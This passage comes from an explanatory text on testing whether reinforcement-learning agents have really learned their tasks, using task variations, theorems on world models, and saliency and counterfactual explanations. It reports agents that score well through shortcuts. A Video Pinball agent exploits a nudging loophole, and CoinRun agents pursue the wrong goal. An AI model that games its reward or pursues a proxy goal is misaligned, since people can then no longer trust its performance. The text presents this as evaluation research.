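4. The agent's expected payoff stays within δ of the best possible after every *local* change, such as fixing or shifting the value of one variable, and after every random mixture of such changes. The agent may know which change took place.

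For almost all environments that satisfy these premises, someone who knows the agent's policy under every change can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The model is exact if δ is zero, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

An agent's decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp will be lit. Flipping the switch lights the lamp with probability p, which the tester doesn't know. The tester tells the agent that the lamp will be forced on with probability q, and that otherwise the switch will be flipped. The chance of light is q + (1 − q)p, and a good agent bets on light only if this is above one half. If the agent changes its bet at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. The choices of an agent that bets correctly at every q therefore encode p, whether or not anyone can find p in its network.

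Premise 2 rules out Pong because the agent's paddle changes the path of the ball. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and change the goal. They assume that:

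1. The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent observes the full state.
2. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach this state and then that one", and always chooses the same action for the same goal and history.
3. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

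Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Then someone can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 24 percentage points if n is 11 and 7.5 points if n is 101. Agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in one of two ways. For example, the agent has to try an action 100 times, and its first move commits it to one of two outcomes: at most k of the tries lead to a chosen next state, or more than k do. If the agent's choice switches when k is about 30, then P, the probability that the action leads to that state, is about 0.3. The same paper proves that this method can't work for agents that pursue only immediate, one-step goals, because such an agent can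 be optimal even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't observe the full state, provided δ is below one half. But the goals in the proof have no time limit, and Cifuentes warns that the result for partly observed environments might not hold if slow solutions are penalised.

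Richens and colleagues point out that even when all the premises hold, the theorem proves only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A strong enough pass on the behaviour standard therefore shows that the information is somewhere in the policy, but not whether the agent meets the causation standard.

### Why one high score isn't enough

The theorems assume low regret across a large set of changes or goals, while an ordinary Pong score covers only one environment and one goal. The paddle-watching agents don't meet this assumption, because their regret is low in the ordinary game and very high when the opponent freezes. An agent without an accurate model must fail on some change or goal in the set, but a benchmark with a single environment may never include that change or goal.

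Even an agent that explicitly learns a model of the game and practises inside it can score well with a poor model. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five such agents, four of which had average returns between 17.7 and 20.8. They froze the agents' models and had a separately trained Pong policy play inside them. Errors soon appeared, including balls that vanished or reversed direction for no reason. New policies trained entirely inside the four high-scoring agents' models averaged returns between −9.6 and −21.0 in the real game.

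The original policies had produced realistic-looking play in the same models. A possible explanation is that each model only had to be accurate in situations its own policy tended to create, and that fresh experience kept correcting it during training. When the researchers stopped updating the models partway through training, some agents got worse and others didn't, so this explains only part of the gap. They also trained each agent only once.

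### If the shortcut works, does it matter?

If the ordinary game is the only one that matters, following the opponent's paddle is a good solution because it wins and avoids the problem of the flickering ball. A user who needed only that game would be right to choose DQN, which scores 19, over IMPALA, which scores 9.

This objection is correct, but few people need an agent to play Pong. Researchers use Atari games to study whether algorithms can learn tasks from images, and a score earned by watching the opponent is weak evidence that they can. Anyone who does want to use the agent must also be sure that the opponent's paddle will remain a reliable cue. The rules of Pong require a player to hit the ball, but the opponent's paddle follows the ball only because it is programmed to. A new opponent could turn DQN's lead over IMPALA into a deficit of about 21 points, and the user could not predict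 this from the original scores.

### Degrees of learning

An agent may follow the ball when the ball is close and the opponent's paddle when the ball is far away, or give some weight to both throughout. A yes-or-no verdict on whether it has "learned Pong" leaves this out. Knowledge is also a matter of degree in the theorems, since the model's guaranteed accuracy depends on how well the agent does and how long its goals are. The guarantee is particularly weak for rare events. For an event with probability P = 0.001, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.005, or nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can satisfy the premises and still be badly wrong about the event.

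A useful claim about what an agent has learned states the task concept, the changes tested and how much of its score the agent kept. "IMPALA's score in Pong fell from 9 to 6 when the opponent froze" is more informative than "IMPALA learned Pong", and it makes clear that nobody has yet tested other changes, such as a faster ball.

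## Does the score survive changes that should not matter?

Freezing the opponent in Pong is a *task variation*, a changed version of the training environment that tests what a policy depends on. The agent usually gets no extra training in the changed version. If the change wouldn't trouble a player who had learned the task concept, a large drop in the score suggests that the policy depends on something else. A drop can also have other causes, so the comparison needs planning.

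### Planning the comparison

In the Atari game Freeway, the player moves a chicken up and down across ten lanes of traffic and gets a point for each crossing. An agent should rely on the cars' positions relative to the chicken, but it might instead rely on their colours or on the usual flow of traffic. Before running any tests, the tester chooses changes that should affect the agent differently depending on which cue it uses, and writes down the expected result for each cue.

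| What the agent relies on | If all cars are black | If all cars stand still |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between cars, wherever they are | Little change | More crossings |
| The cars' colours | Large drop | No drop |
| The usual flow of traffic | Little change | Large drop |

Writing the predictions down before the test matters because a tester can explain almost any drop in score afterwards. Testing both changes also helps, because black cars and motionless cars are both new to the agent. If it fails only when the cars stop, unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failure.

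The tester then runs several agents from separate training runs in both versions and reports the change with an interval. Raw scores can mislead, because a variation may give more or fewer points to everyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* and *JAXtari* therefore subtract the score of random play:

performance change = ((S′ − R′) − (S − R)) / |S − R|

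S and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the ordinary game, and S′ and R′ are their scores in the changed one. A result of −100% means the agent does no better than random play in the changed game. In Freeway, PPO agents scored 31 in the ordinary game and 7.56 with the cars stopped, while random play scored 0 in the ordinary game and 0.53 with the cars stopped. The agents' lead over random play fell from 31 to 7.03, a change of (7.03 − 31)/31, or −77%.

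*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simpler formula, dividing the change in reward by the ordinary reward. That works if the lowest possible score is 0, but where returns can be negative, a fall from −10 to −20 would count as a 100% gain. The study sets a better example in its testing, which covered ten trained agents per algorithm after every million training steps.

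### Memorised moves

Researchers developed this method gradually, by ruling out ways to score well without learning the task. The crudest is to repeat a memorised sequence of actions, which works because almost all Atari games are deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good sequence of actions and then repeats it, whatever is on the screen. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

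The paper's remedy is *sticky actions*, the 25% chance mentioned earlier that an action is repeated. If a memorised sequence has a new action at each of 20 steps, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late move.

On the game Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's score from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute fell from 1,432 to 148 and DQN didn't fall at all. (Both algorithms also trained with sticky actions, so this tests whether an algorithm can cope with randomness, and not whether a finished policy can.)

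A small drop under sticky actions is normal. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions typically lower the scores of DQN and Rainbow but leave Rainbow ahead. An alternative is to start each episode with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. This is a weaker test because the game is deterministic after those steps, and methods like the Brute still do well. *First return, then explore* (2020) found that many recent papers used it anyway.

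### Memorised levels

Sticky actions leave the level unchanged, so an agent can still memorise its layout. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and avoids obstacles to collect a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so researchers can make as many levels as they like and keep some for testing.

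The team trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, with five training runs for each number, and tested them on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied the same approach to the 16 Procgen games and recommended training on 500 levels. In most games, agents scored much higher on the training levels than on the test levels. In some of the others, the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both.

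Testing on new levels can reveal that an agent has memorised the old ones, but not that it relies on a shortcut that works in every level. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand end in both the training and test levels.

### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

The moved-coin experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained PPO agents on ordinary levels and then put the coin in random places. An agent that had learned to collect the coin should go to it wherever it is. Instead, the agents generally ran to the end of the level, as expected of agents that had learned to go right. This result was consistent across training runs.

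The researchers counted two kinds of failure separately. An agent that dies or gets stuck can't play the level, while one that reaches the end without the coin can play it but pursues the wrong goal, which they call *goal misgeneralisation*. Both agents get a return of 0, so the average return doesn't show which failure occurred.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect a coin that it couldn't see. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without that comparison, the standard agent's score would look like partial success. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

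The correct goal isn't always obvious from training. In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The test shows that the agent relied on colour more than shape, but neither choice would have been a mistake, because nothing in training had indicated which feature mattered.

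Slightly more varied training can correct the goal an agent learns. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

Other shortcuts are harder to remove. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. *Spurious Tool Use* found that rewarding language-model agents for using a tool only when it was needed stopped irrelevant tags from affecting their tool use, without making their answers worse.

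### Changing one thing at a time

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made much smaller changes to the Atari game Amidar. The player walks along the lines of a grid, avoiding five enemies, and earns points for each line segment covered for the first time. The researchers built an editable version of the game, then started a trained DQN agent on a board with one segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

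The paper distinguishes between states that an agent meets in its normal play, states that it could reach by playing differently, and states that no sequence of actions can produce, such as the board with a segment filled in at the start. States of this last kind make a strict test because the agent can't have seen them in training.

The agent did worst when the researchers filled in one to four segments or moved the player's starting position. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before the agent had covered a single segment. Littman, one of the researchers, sums up the result as "Instead of learning principles, learned a path" in the slides *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms*.

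To check whether the variations were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on each one. This table compares those agents' rewards with the original agent's reward on the ordinary board.

| Variation | Reward of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| Player starts elsewhere | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| One enemy shifted along its path | 74% |
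| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

An agent can learn to play the first four variations well, so difficulty doesn't explain a collapse on them. But even a specially trained agent earned little reward when the enemies were removed, so a low score on that variation is poor evidence against the original agent. This is surprising, because removing enemies seems to make the game easier.

More varied training also helped here. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions collected almost twice as much reward on the variations as the standard agent. One reason, according to *Explore-Go* (2024), is that an agent that learns from more situations is less likely to rely on a correlation that holds only in some of them.

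### HackAtari

Rebuilding every Atari game would take a lot of work, and the original code isn't public. The HackAtari software instead changes the console's working memory while the game runs. Its developers find which memory cell holds, say, a car's position or a boxer's colour, and the software overwrites that cell. Besides stopping the cars in Freeway, it can line up the drifting ice floes in Frostbite and hold them still, remove the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, or shift the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel.

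*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* used HackAtari to test agents on variations of 17 games. Its full list has 32 variations, although it gives the number as 30 in one place. The agents came from six deep-learning algorithms and several object-based methods, which first extract the objects from the picture. All had trained only on the ordinary games.

The study describes its three seeds inconsistently. In one place they are three trained agents with 30 episodes each, and elsewhere they are three evaluation seeds with ten episodes each. This matters because only separate training runs can show whether a newly trained agent would fail in the same way.

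Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score over the whole set of variations. IMPALA still averaged more than a human expert, but its score dropped by more than half on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested with people. The other deep-learning agents lost more.

The object-based agents with decision trees, known as SCoBots, lost the least, about 20% overall and under 30% on 9 of the 15 games. But some object-based agents started with lower scores, which had less room to fall. In ordinary Boxing, for example, one of them scored 51, while PPO scored 99.

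Boxing also gives the clearest example of reliance on appearance. When the researchers coloured the player's boxer red, the six deep-learning agents, which had scored between 77 and 99, scored between −7 and −1, no better than random play. None of the object-based agents lost more than 14 points.

At least one drop in the study suggests the flawed reward described earlier rather than a visual shortcut. In Kangaroo, agents of both kinds scored almost nothing once the monkeys and coconuts were removed, even though the way to the captured joey was now safe. Removing the monkeys took away the points that agents earn by punching them.

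### Why one variation isn't enough

The Freeway results show that a tester can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a single change. In the last column of the table, the cars also stand still, but in different places, apparently at the edge of the screen.

| | Ordinary game | Black cars | Cars stopped | Cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| C51 | 32 | 18 | 0 | 34 |
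| i-DQN | 33 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| M-DQN | 34 | 25 | 0.4 | 40 |
| PPO | 31 | 25 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 28 | 35 | 11 |

For every algorithm except IMPALA, stopping the cars reduced crossings more than painting them black did. By the predictions made at the start, this suggests that these agents rely on the flow of traffic. However, M-DQN, PPO and C51 can manage without moving traffic, since M-DQN and PPO did better than usual when the cars stood at the edge, and C51 did about as well as usual. These three seem to struggle with motionless cars in particular places.

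IMPALA shows the opposite pattern. It copes well with stationary cars in the first stopped version but often doesn't in the second, so a tester who had used only the first would have overestimated how well it handles them.

### Was the changed game simply harder?

A drop in score means little if the variation makes the game harder for any player. The researchers chose changes that they expected to make the games easier, or at least no harder, and tested 15 of them on people. They recruited 160 participants online and analysed 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing, left early or had technical problems. (The figure 134 also appears in the main text.) Each person practised one ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it for 15.

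People's average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. In Freeway, they rose from 18 crossings to 36 when the cars stopped, and in Kangaroo from 460 points to 2,431. People did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

The study has weaknesses as a control because everyone played the variation last, when they were most practiced, and no comparison group played the ordinary game twice. The sample instruction screen for Freeway also told players that all the cars had stopped, which the agents had to find out for themselves.

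The groups were also small, and the 95% intervals for the two versions overlap in 9 of the 15 games. Since the same people played both versions, the overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, but it leaves the improvement uncertain. In ordinary Boxing, the participants scored slightly below random play, so they had almost no performance to lose.

The strength of this objection therefore depends on the game. In Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest, people improved so much that extra difficulty is not a plausible explanation for the agents' collapse. In Boxing, a change of colour leaves the rules and the opponent unchanged, so the conclusion hardly depends on the human data. But in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, extra difficulty may explain part of the drop. The original *HackAtari* (2024) paper added the kind of check that Witty and colleagues had used, training agents directly on some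 variations to confirm that those variations could be learned.

### A lifetime of other experience

People also had an advantage that no practice session can remove, because they already knew that a parked car can't run anyone over and that a red shirt doesn't change how a boxer moves. A Freeway agent has trained only on Freeway, where cars never stop, so nothing in its training shows it what to do when they do.

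This is a good objection to the study's title. The people and agents had such different experience that comparing them can't show that people learn better from the same experience. A fair comparison would need people who had never seen anything but one Atari game, or agents with far broader training.

But the objection only explains why the agents learned what they did. If an agent's score collapses when its boxer turns red, its policy depends on colour, whatever the cause, and a user needs to know that to predict when the agent will fail.

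Lack of outside experience also can't explain all the differences between agents. IMPALA learned from the same single games as DQN, yet kept far more of its score in Pong when the opponent froze. SCoBots did better still, though their designers had built in the human assumption that the world consists of objects. The CoinRun agents needed only a few levels with a misplaced coin, which is far less experience than a person gains in childhood.

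### Rebuilt games

HackAtari can change only what the game keeps in its memory. The ladders in Kangaroo, for example, are fixed, so HackAtari can't move them to test whether an agent looks for a ladder or has memorised a route. *JAXtari* solves this by rewriting more than 45 games from scratch, so testers can edit the rules.

Its first experiment trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games, with three training runs per game, and showed the same pattern. Scores fell on most variations, including simplifications, and in several games they fell even when only the pictures of the objects changed and the play stayed the same. Training took about 180 hours on a graphics processor and testing all the variations took two, so computing time is a poor reason to skip such tests.

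The paper also warns that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy, so a lower score may not reveal a fault in the agent. It recommends reporting results separately for changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards, and not mixing simplified versions with harder ones.

### Drop, no drop, or a drop in some runs

If the changed game is no harder and offers at least as many points, a drop in score shows that the policy depends on something the tester changed. It doesn't show that the agent learned nothing, and it may not identify what the agent relied on, as the second set of stopped cars in Freeway shows. Watching the failed episodes can narrow this down, because an agent that runs skilfully past the coin has a different problem from one that stands still.

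If the score doesn't drop, the tester can reject the hypotheses that predicted a drop, but only for the change tested. An agent that already plays at random will pass every such test, so the result is informative only if the agent scored better than random before the change. A wide interval around "no change" is equally uninformative.

When only some training runs show a drop, the algorithm doesn't reliably produce either kind of policy. Someone who needs a single agent can still use one that passed, but a claim about the algorithm has to include the failures, which the average doesn't show. PPO's score of 7.56 with the cars stopped has an interval from 0 to 20. One trained agent may have crossed regularly while the others never did, or all of them may have crossed occasionally, and telling which happened would require a separate score for each agent.

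## What can explanation tools reveal about how a score was earned?

A task variation can only test a dependence that someone has already thought of. A tester who never suspects that a Freeway agent relies on moving traffic has no reason to stop the cars. Explanation tools help testers form such suspicions by marking the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choice, picking out revealing moments of play, or constructing a scene in which the agent would have acted differently. For an agent like A, which gets most of its average score from rare jackpot episodes, these tools can suggest how those episodes differed from the rest.

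The results are easy to read too much into. In Pong, for example, the importance maps highlighted the ball even for agents whose performance collapsed once the opponent disappeared.

### How saliency maps work

A saliency map colours each part of the picture according to how strongly it affects the network's output, such as the probability of moving left. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested three ways of measuring this:

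- **Gradient maps** show how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. For an output f and a pixel x, this is the size of the derivative ∂f/∂x. One backward pass through the network gives the value for every pixel.
- **Blurring maps** come from blurring one small patch of the picture, running the network again and recording the change in its output. The software repeats this across the whole screen.
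- **Object-masking maps** treat each object as a unit. The software finds an enemy, say, paints over it with the background colour and records the change in the agent's estimate of future reward. If the estimate for moving left falls from 5.0 to 3.2, the enemy gets a salience of 1.8.

The three methods can give different results for the same frame because the network may respond differently to a slight change in a ball's brightness than to the ball's disappearance. Blurring and masking also produce images that the game would never show, so the network's response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally plays.

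Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a fourth method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It leaves the picture alone and divides the network's output among the neurons that contributed to it, working backwards one layer at a time:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i in the layer below contributed to neuron j's activity. If neuron j has a relevance of 10 and two neurons contributed 6 and 2 to its activity, they receive relevances of 7.5 and 2.5. At the bottom layer, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original output.

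### Pinball without flippers

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this method to a network that played Atari's Video Pinball better than people do. After long training, the maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball from falling off the table. When the researchers watched the episodes in which these maps occurred, they saw that the agent never used the flippers. Instead, it nudged the table to pass the ball through one switch four times, which earned an extra ball, and then steered it to another switch and bounced it back and forth there indefinitely.

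The software penalises a player who nudges too hard or too often, but the agent had learned to stay just below the limit. A real pinball machine would end the game after a few strong shoves. The agent's high score had nothing to do with luck, but it came from a loophole in the simulation. The researchers found the loophole through the maps, though counting the agent's button presses would have shown more directly that it didn't use the flippers.

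The paper's second game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and keeps hitting bricks from above. The researchers trained six agents, saved 200 snapshots of each, and ran every snapshot on the same recorded frames. For each object they calculated

relative relevance = (relevance on the object / relevance in the whole frame) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

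A value of 1 means that the object's pixels matter as much as the average pixel. The ball's value rose first, before the agents could play passably. The paddle's value rose a few epochs later (an epoch was 100,000 training updates). The tunnel became relevant after 40 to 50 epochs, and its value levelled off at around epoch 80. A learning curve would have shown the agents improving, but not the order in which these objects became relevant.

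Gradient maps of the same networks did not highlight the tunnel, and they were strongest around the ball rather than on it. A researcher who had used only gradient maps would have missed the apparent change in strategy.

In the same paper, maps for an image classifier suggested that it recognised horses by a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photos. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing photos. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The paper reports no comparable test for the Breakout tunnel.

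### Do the stories hold up?

Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers run such tests. In 90 papers that cited saliency methods, they found 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence, all from 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 claims (7%) had further experimental support.

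In one of those three cases, the maps had suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was repeating memorised movements. The researchers placed an extra pellet right beside its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. By contrast, it is hard to imagine an experiment that could disprove the claim that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

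Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every claim into a standard form:

*{These objects} are salient, so the agent has learned {this representation}, which results in {this behaviour}.*

For Breakout, the claim is that salient bricks mean the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore steers the ball towards it. Stated this way, the claim can be tested, because if the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be about as salient.

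The researchers tested three such claims with Toybox, a set of editable Atari games, on agents trained with an algorithm called A2C.

In a Breakout experiment, researchers slid the whole pattern of bricks sideways, including the tunnel through it. Salience on the tunnel weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well, or mirroring the scene, didn't restore the original salience. The salience therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so the map isn't evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The experiment doesn't rule that out, though, because it measured salience and not where the agent sent the ball.

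The result also raises a doubt about the relevance curves of Lapuschkin and colleagues. They measured tunnels only in the leftmost and rightmost columns of the wall, so their curves can't show whether the network responds to gaps or to those two places. But the two studies used different algorithms and maps, so this is a reason to repeat the test rather than a refutation.

**The score display in Amidar.** The number showing the current score was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible explanation is that the agent used the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route. The researchers changed the display in four ways, without changing the play:

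- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They froze it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes to the display altered the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early. The agent therefore did depend on the display, and the maps had pointed to a real weakness. But salience on the display followed nearly the same course regardless of how the change affected the reward. For object-masking maps, the correlations between the change in salience and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. (The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations statistically insignificant, but its table shows only one insignificant correlation.) Even the highest accounts for less than 8% of the variance, so the maps were almost useless for judging how much the agent relied on the score.

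**Nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to light up on the maps as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for close ones. With object masking, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between distance and salience, so viewers had read the pattern into those maps. The paper reports no correlation for blurring maps either, but its figures for ordinary play give correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies, meaning closer enemies were somewhat more salient. When the researchers repositioned the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. Something else that tends to happen when enemies are near may have caused the original pattern.

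Later researchers have partly answered this criticism with editable games such as HackAtari, which make it much easier to test what a saliency map suggests. These games don't make the maps themselves more reliable, though, and a newer saliency method did no better than guessing in the largest of the user studies described below.

### Clips of telling moments

A saliency map explains one frame of an evaluation that may contain millions. Policy summaries reduce the evaluation to a few short clips. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) choose the clips using the agent's records of how often it met each situation, what it did there, and how much future reward it expected. Their software can pick common or rare situations, moments the agent rates better or worse than any that could come next, and likely paths from a bad moment to a good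 one.

It can also pick moments when the agent's behaviour is hard to predict. The measure of unpredictability is −Σ p ln p / ln N, where p is the frequency of each action and N is the number of possible actions. This is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 1 if it chooses all the actions equally often. An agent that splits its choices evenly between two of four actions scores 0.5.

The same framework includes a rule for *reward outliers*. It flags an action a in a situation z if

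|average reward for a in z − overall average reward| > λ × standard deviation

where the user chooses λ. The rule applies to situations and actions, not to whole episodes, which matters for an agent like A. Suppose A has stepped through the same doorway 1,000 times and found 990 points behind it once. The average reward for that step is 0.99, and the rule may not flag it. A tester who is looking for lucky episodes should therefore sort the raw rewards and returns as well. Sequeira and Gervasio describe the rule in an appendix and didn't try it on users.

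They recruited 82 people to test the clips and analysed the answers of 77. The clips showed three agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and then a river, and each person saw 6 of 11 kinds of summary. Clips of only favourable or only unfavourable moments gave people wrong ideas about the agents, while a mixture of common and rare situations worked fairly well. One agent had trained with such a heavy penalty for falling into the river that it never got across. None of the 11 summaries gave people an accurate impression of its overall ability. People tended to think it needed practice everywhere, when its main problem was the river.

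A reel of only agent A's jackpot episodes would mislead in the same way, so a tester also needs clips of the agent's ordinary episodes.

### Scenes in which the agent would act differently

A *counterfactual state* is the real scene changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. For example, a Space Invaders agent might move left and shoot, but move right if one particular alien were missing. The scene without that alien is then a counterfactual state, and it suggests that the alien matters to the agent's choice.

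Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained a network to draw such scenes. A simpler method searches recorded games for the most similar frame in which the agent acted differently. Recorded frames are always genuine, but even among 25 million of them, the closest match sometimes differed in too many ways to be useful as an explanation.

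A different weakness of drawn scenes is that the agent might not act differently in them. You can check by showing the scene to the agent, as Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) did in *GANterfactual-RL* with scenes from Olson's method. The agents chose the predicted action in only 17% to 28% of cases. For the two Space Invaders agents that Olson and colleagues had trained, the rates were 17% and 18%. So most of the explanations, taken literally, were wrong about what the agent would do.

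The newer method of Huber and colleagues raised the share to between 46% and 70%. The test may have somewhat understated how well both methods work, because these agents take in four consecutive frames and the researchers supplied the same drawn frame four times, so nothing in the scene appeared to move. Still, Atrey and colleagues had asked for this kind of test, and it gives users a number for how far to trust an explanation.

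### Explanations in words

A language model can turn an agent's records into prose. The tester gives it a log of what the agent observed and did, sometimes with a simple decision tree fitted to the agent's choices, and asks why the agent took a particular action. The answer is easy to read, but a language model given only the log has no information about the calculations inside the agent's network. It may give the reason a human player would have had. It may also *hallucinate*, for example by mentioning an enemy that wasn't on the screen.

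If a language model's explanation includes an enemy that wasn't there, the tester can catch the error by checking the log. A wrong reason for the agent's action is harder to catch, because it can fit everything the agent did. To test the reason, the tester can have the language model predict the agent's action in an altered scene, then run the agent in that scene to see if the prediction was right.

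### Investigating an outlier episode

These tools are most useful as steps in an investigation. For suspected outlier episodes, it could go like this:

1. **Find the outliers.** Sort the episodes by return and calculate how much of the total reward the top few supply. Agent A's jackpots make up 5% of its episodes and 84% of its reward.
2. **Find the turning point.** Go back from the large reward to the moment when the agent's play began to differ from its usual play. A sudden jump in its estimate of future reward is a good clue.
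3. **Compare with typical episodes.** Produce the same explanations for ordinary episodes in which the agent was in a similar place at a similar time. If there are thousands of maps, software can group the similar ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues found in this way that an image classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures, which they had missed when they inspected the maps by eye.
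4. **Form a hypothesis.** Write it in the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, along with its rivals and the result that each one predicts.
5. **Replay with one thing changed.** Start from a saved state, change a single feature, and let the agent continue with fresh random draws. If the network has a memory, restore that too.

Suppose agent A plays in a maze with ten coins worth 1 point each and a vault worth 990. The vault's door opens briefly at a random moment. A guard stands beside the door and walks away whenever it opens. The designers wanted the agent to watch the door.

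A random policy never gets into the vault in time, so chance alone doesn't explain the jackpots. The tester makes blurring maps for ten jackpot episodes, and they highlight the area around the door. In ordinary episodes, when A walks down the same corridor, the maps highlight the coins. A language model reads the logs and writes that the agent "saw the open door and seized its chance". The maps can't confirm this plausible explanation, because the guard's empty post is so close to the door that one blurred patch covers both. A may have been reacting to the missing guard, or heading that way regardless.

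The first ten jackpot episodes suggested the hypotheses, so the tester now takes ten others and, in each one, saves the state 20 steps before A reaches the vault. The tester then replays each version of each state ten times.

| Change to the saved state | If A watches the door | If A watches the guard | If A was going there anyway | Replays in which A reaches the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Often | Often | Often | 88 of 100 |
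| A distant coin removed | Often | Often | Often | 86 of 100 |
| Door shut, guard still gone | Rarely | Often | Often | 85 of 100 |
| Door open, guard back beside it | Often | Rarely | Often | 6 of 100 |

Only the guard hypothesis fits all four rows. The coin row shows that not every edit makes A lose its way. The guard has to go back *beside* the door, because a guard in the doorway would also block A's path, so the edit would change two things at once. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention.

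A has never seen a guard next to an open door, so that combination may simply have confused it. To check, the tester takes 100 states from ordinary episodes and removes the guard, leaving the door shut. A turns towards the vault in 79 of them, compared with 3 when the guard stays. Confusion would be unlikely to send A to the same place so consistently.

A's jackpots are therefore more than luck, but they depend on a shortcut. Its mean return of 59.5 will hold only as long as guards leave when vaults open. If A had reached the door about equally often in all four rows, the jackpots would have depended on whether the vault happened to open while A was on its way.

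### Can people spot a flawed agent?

The tester in this example knew what to look for. Several studies have measured whether explanations help people who don't.

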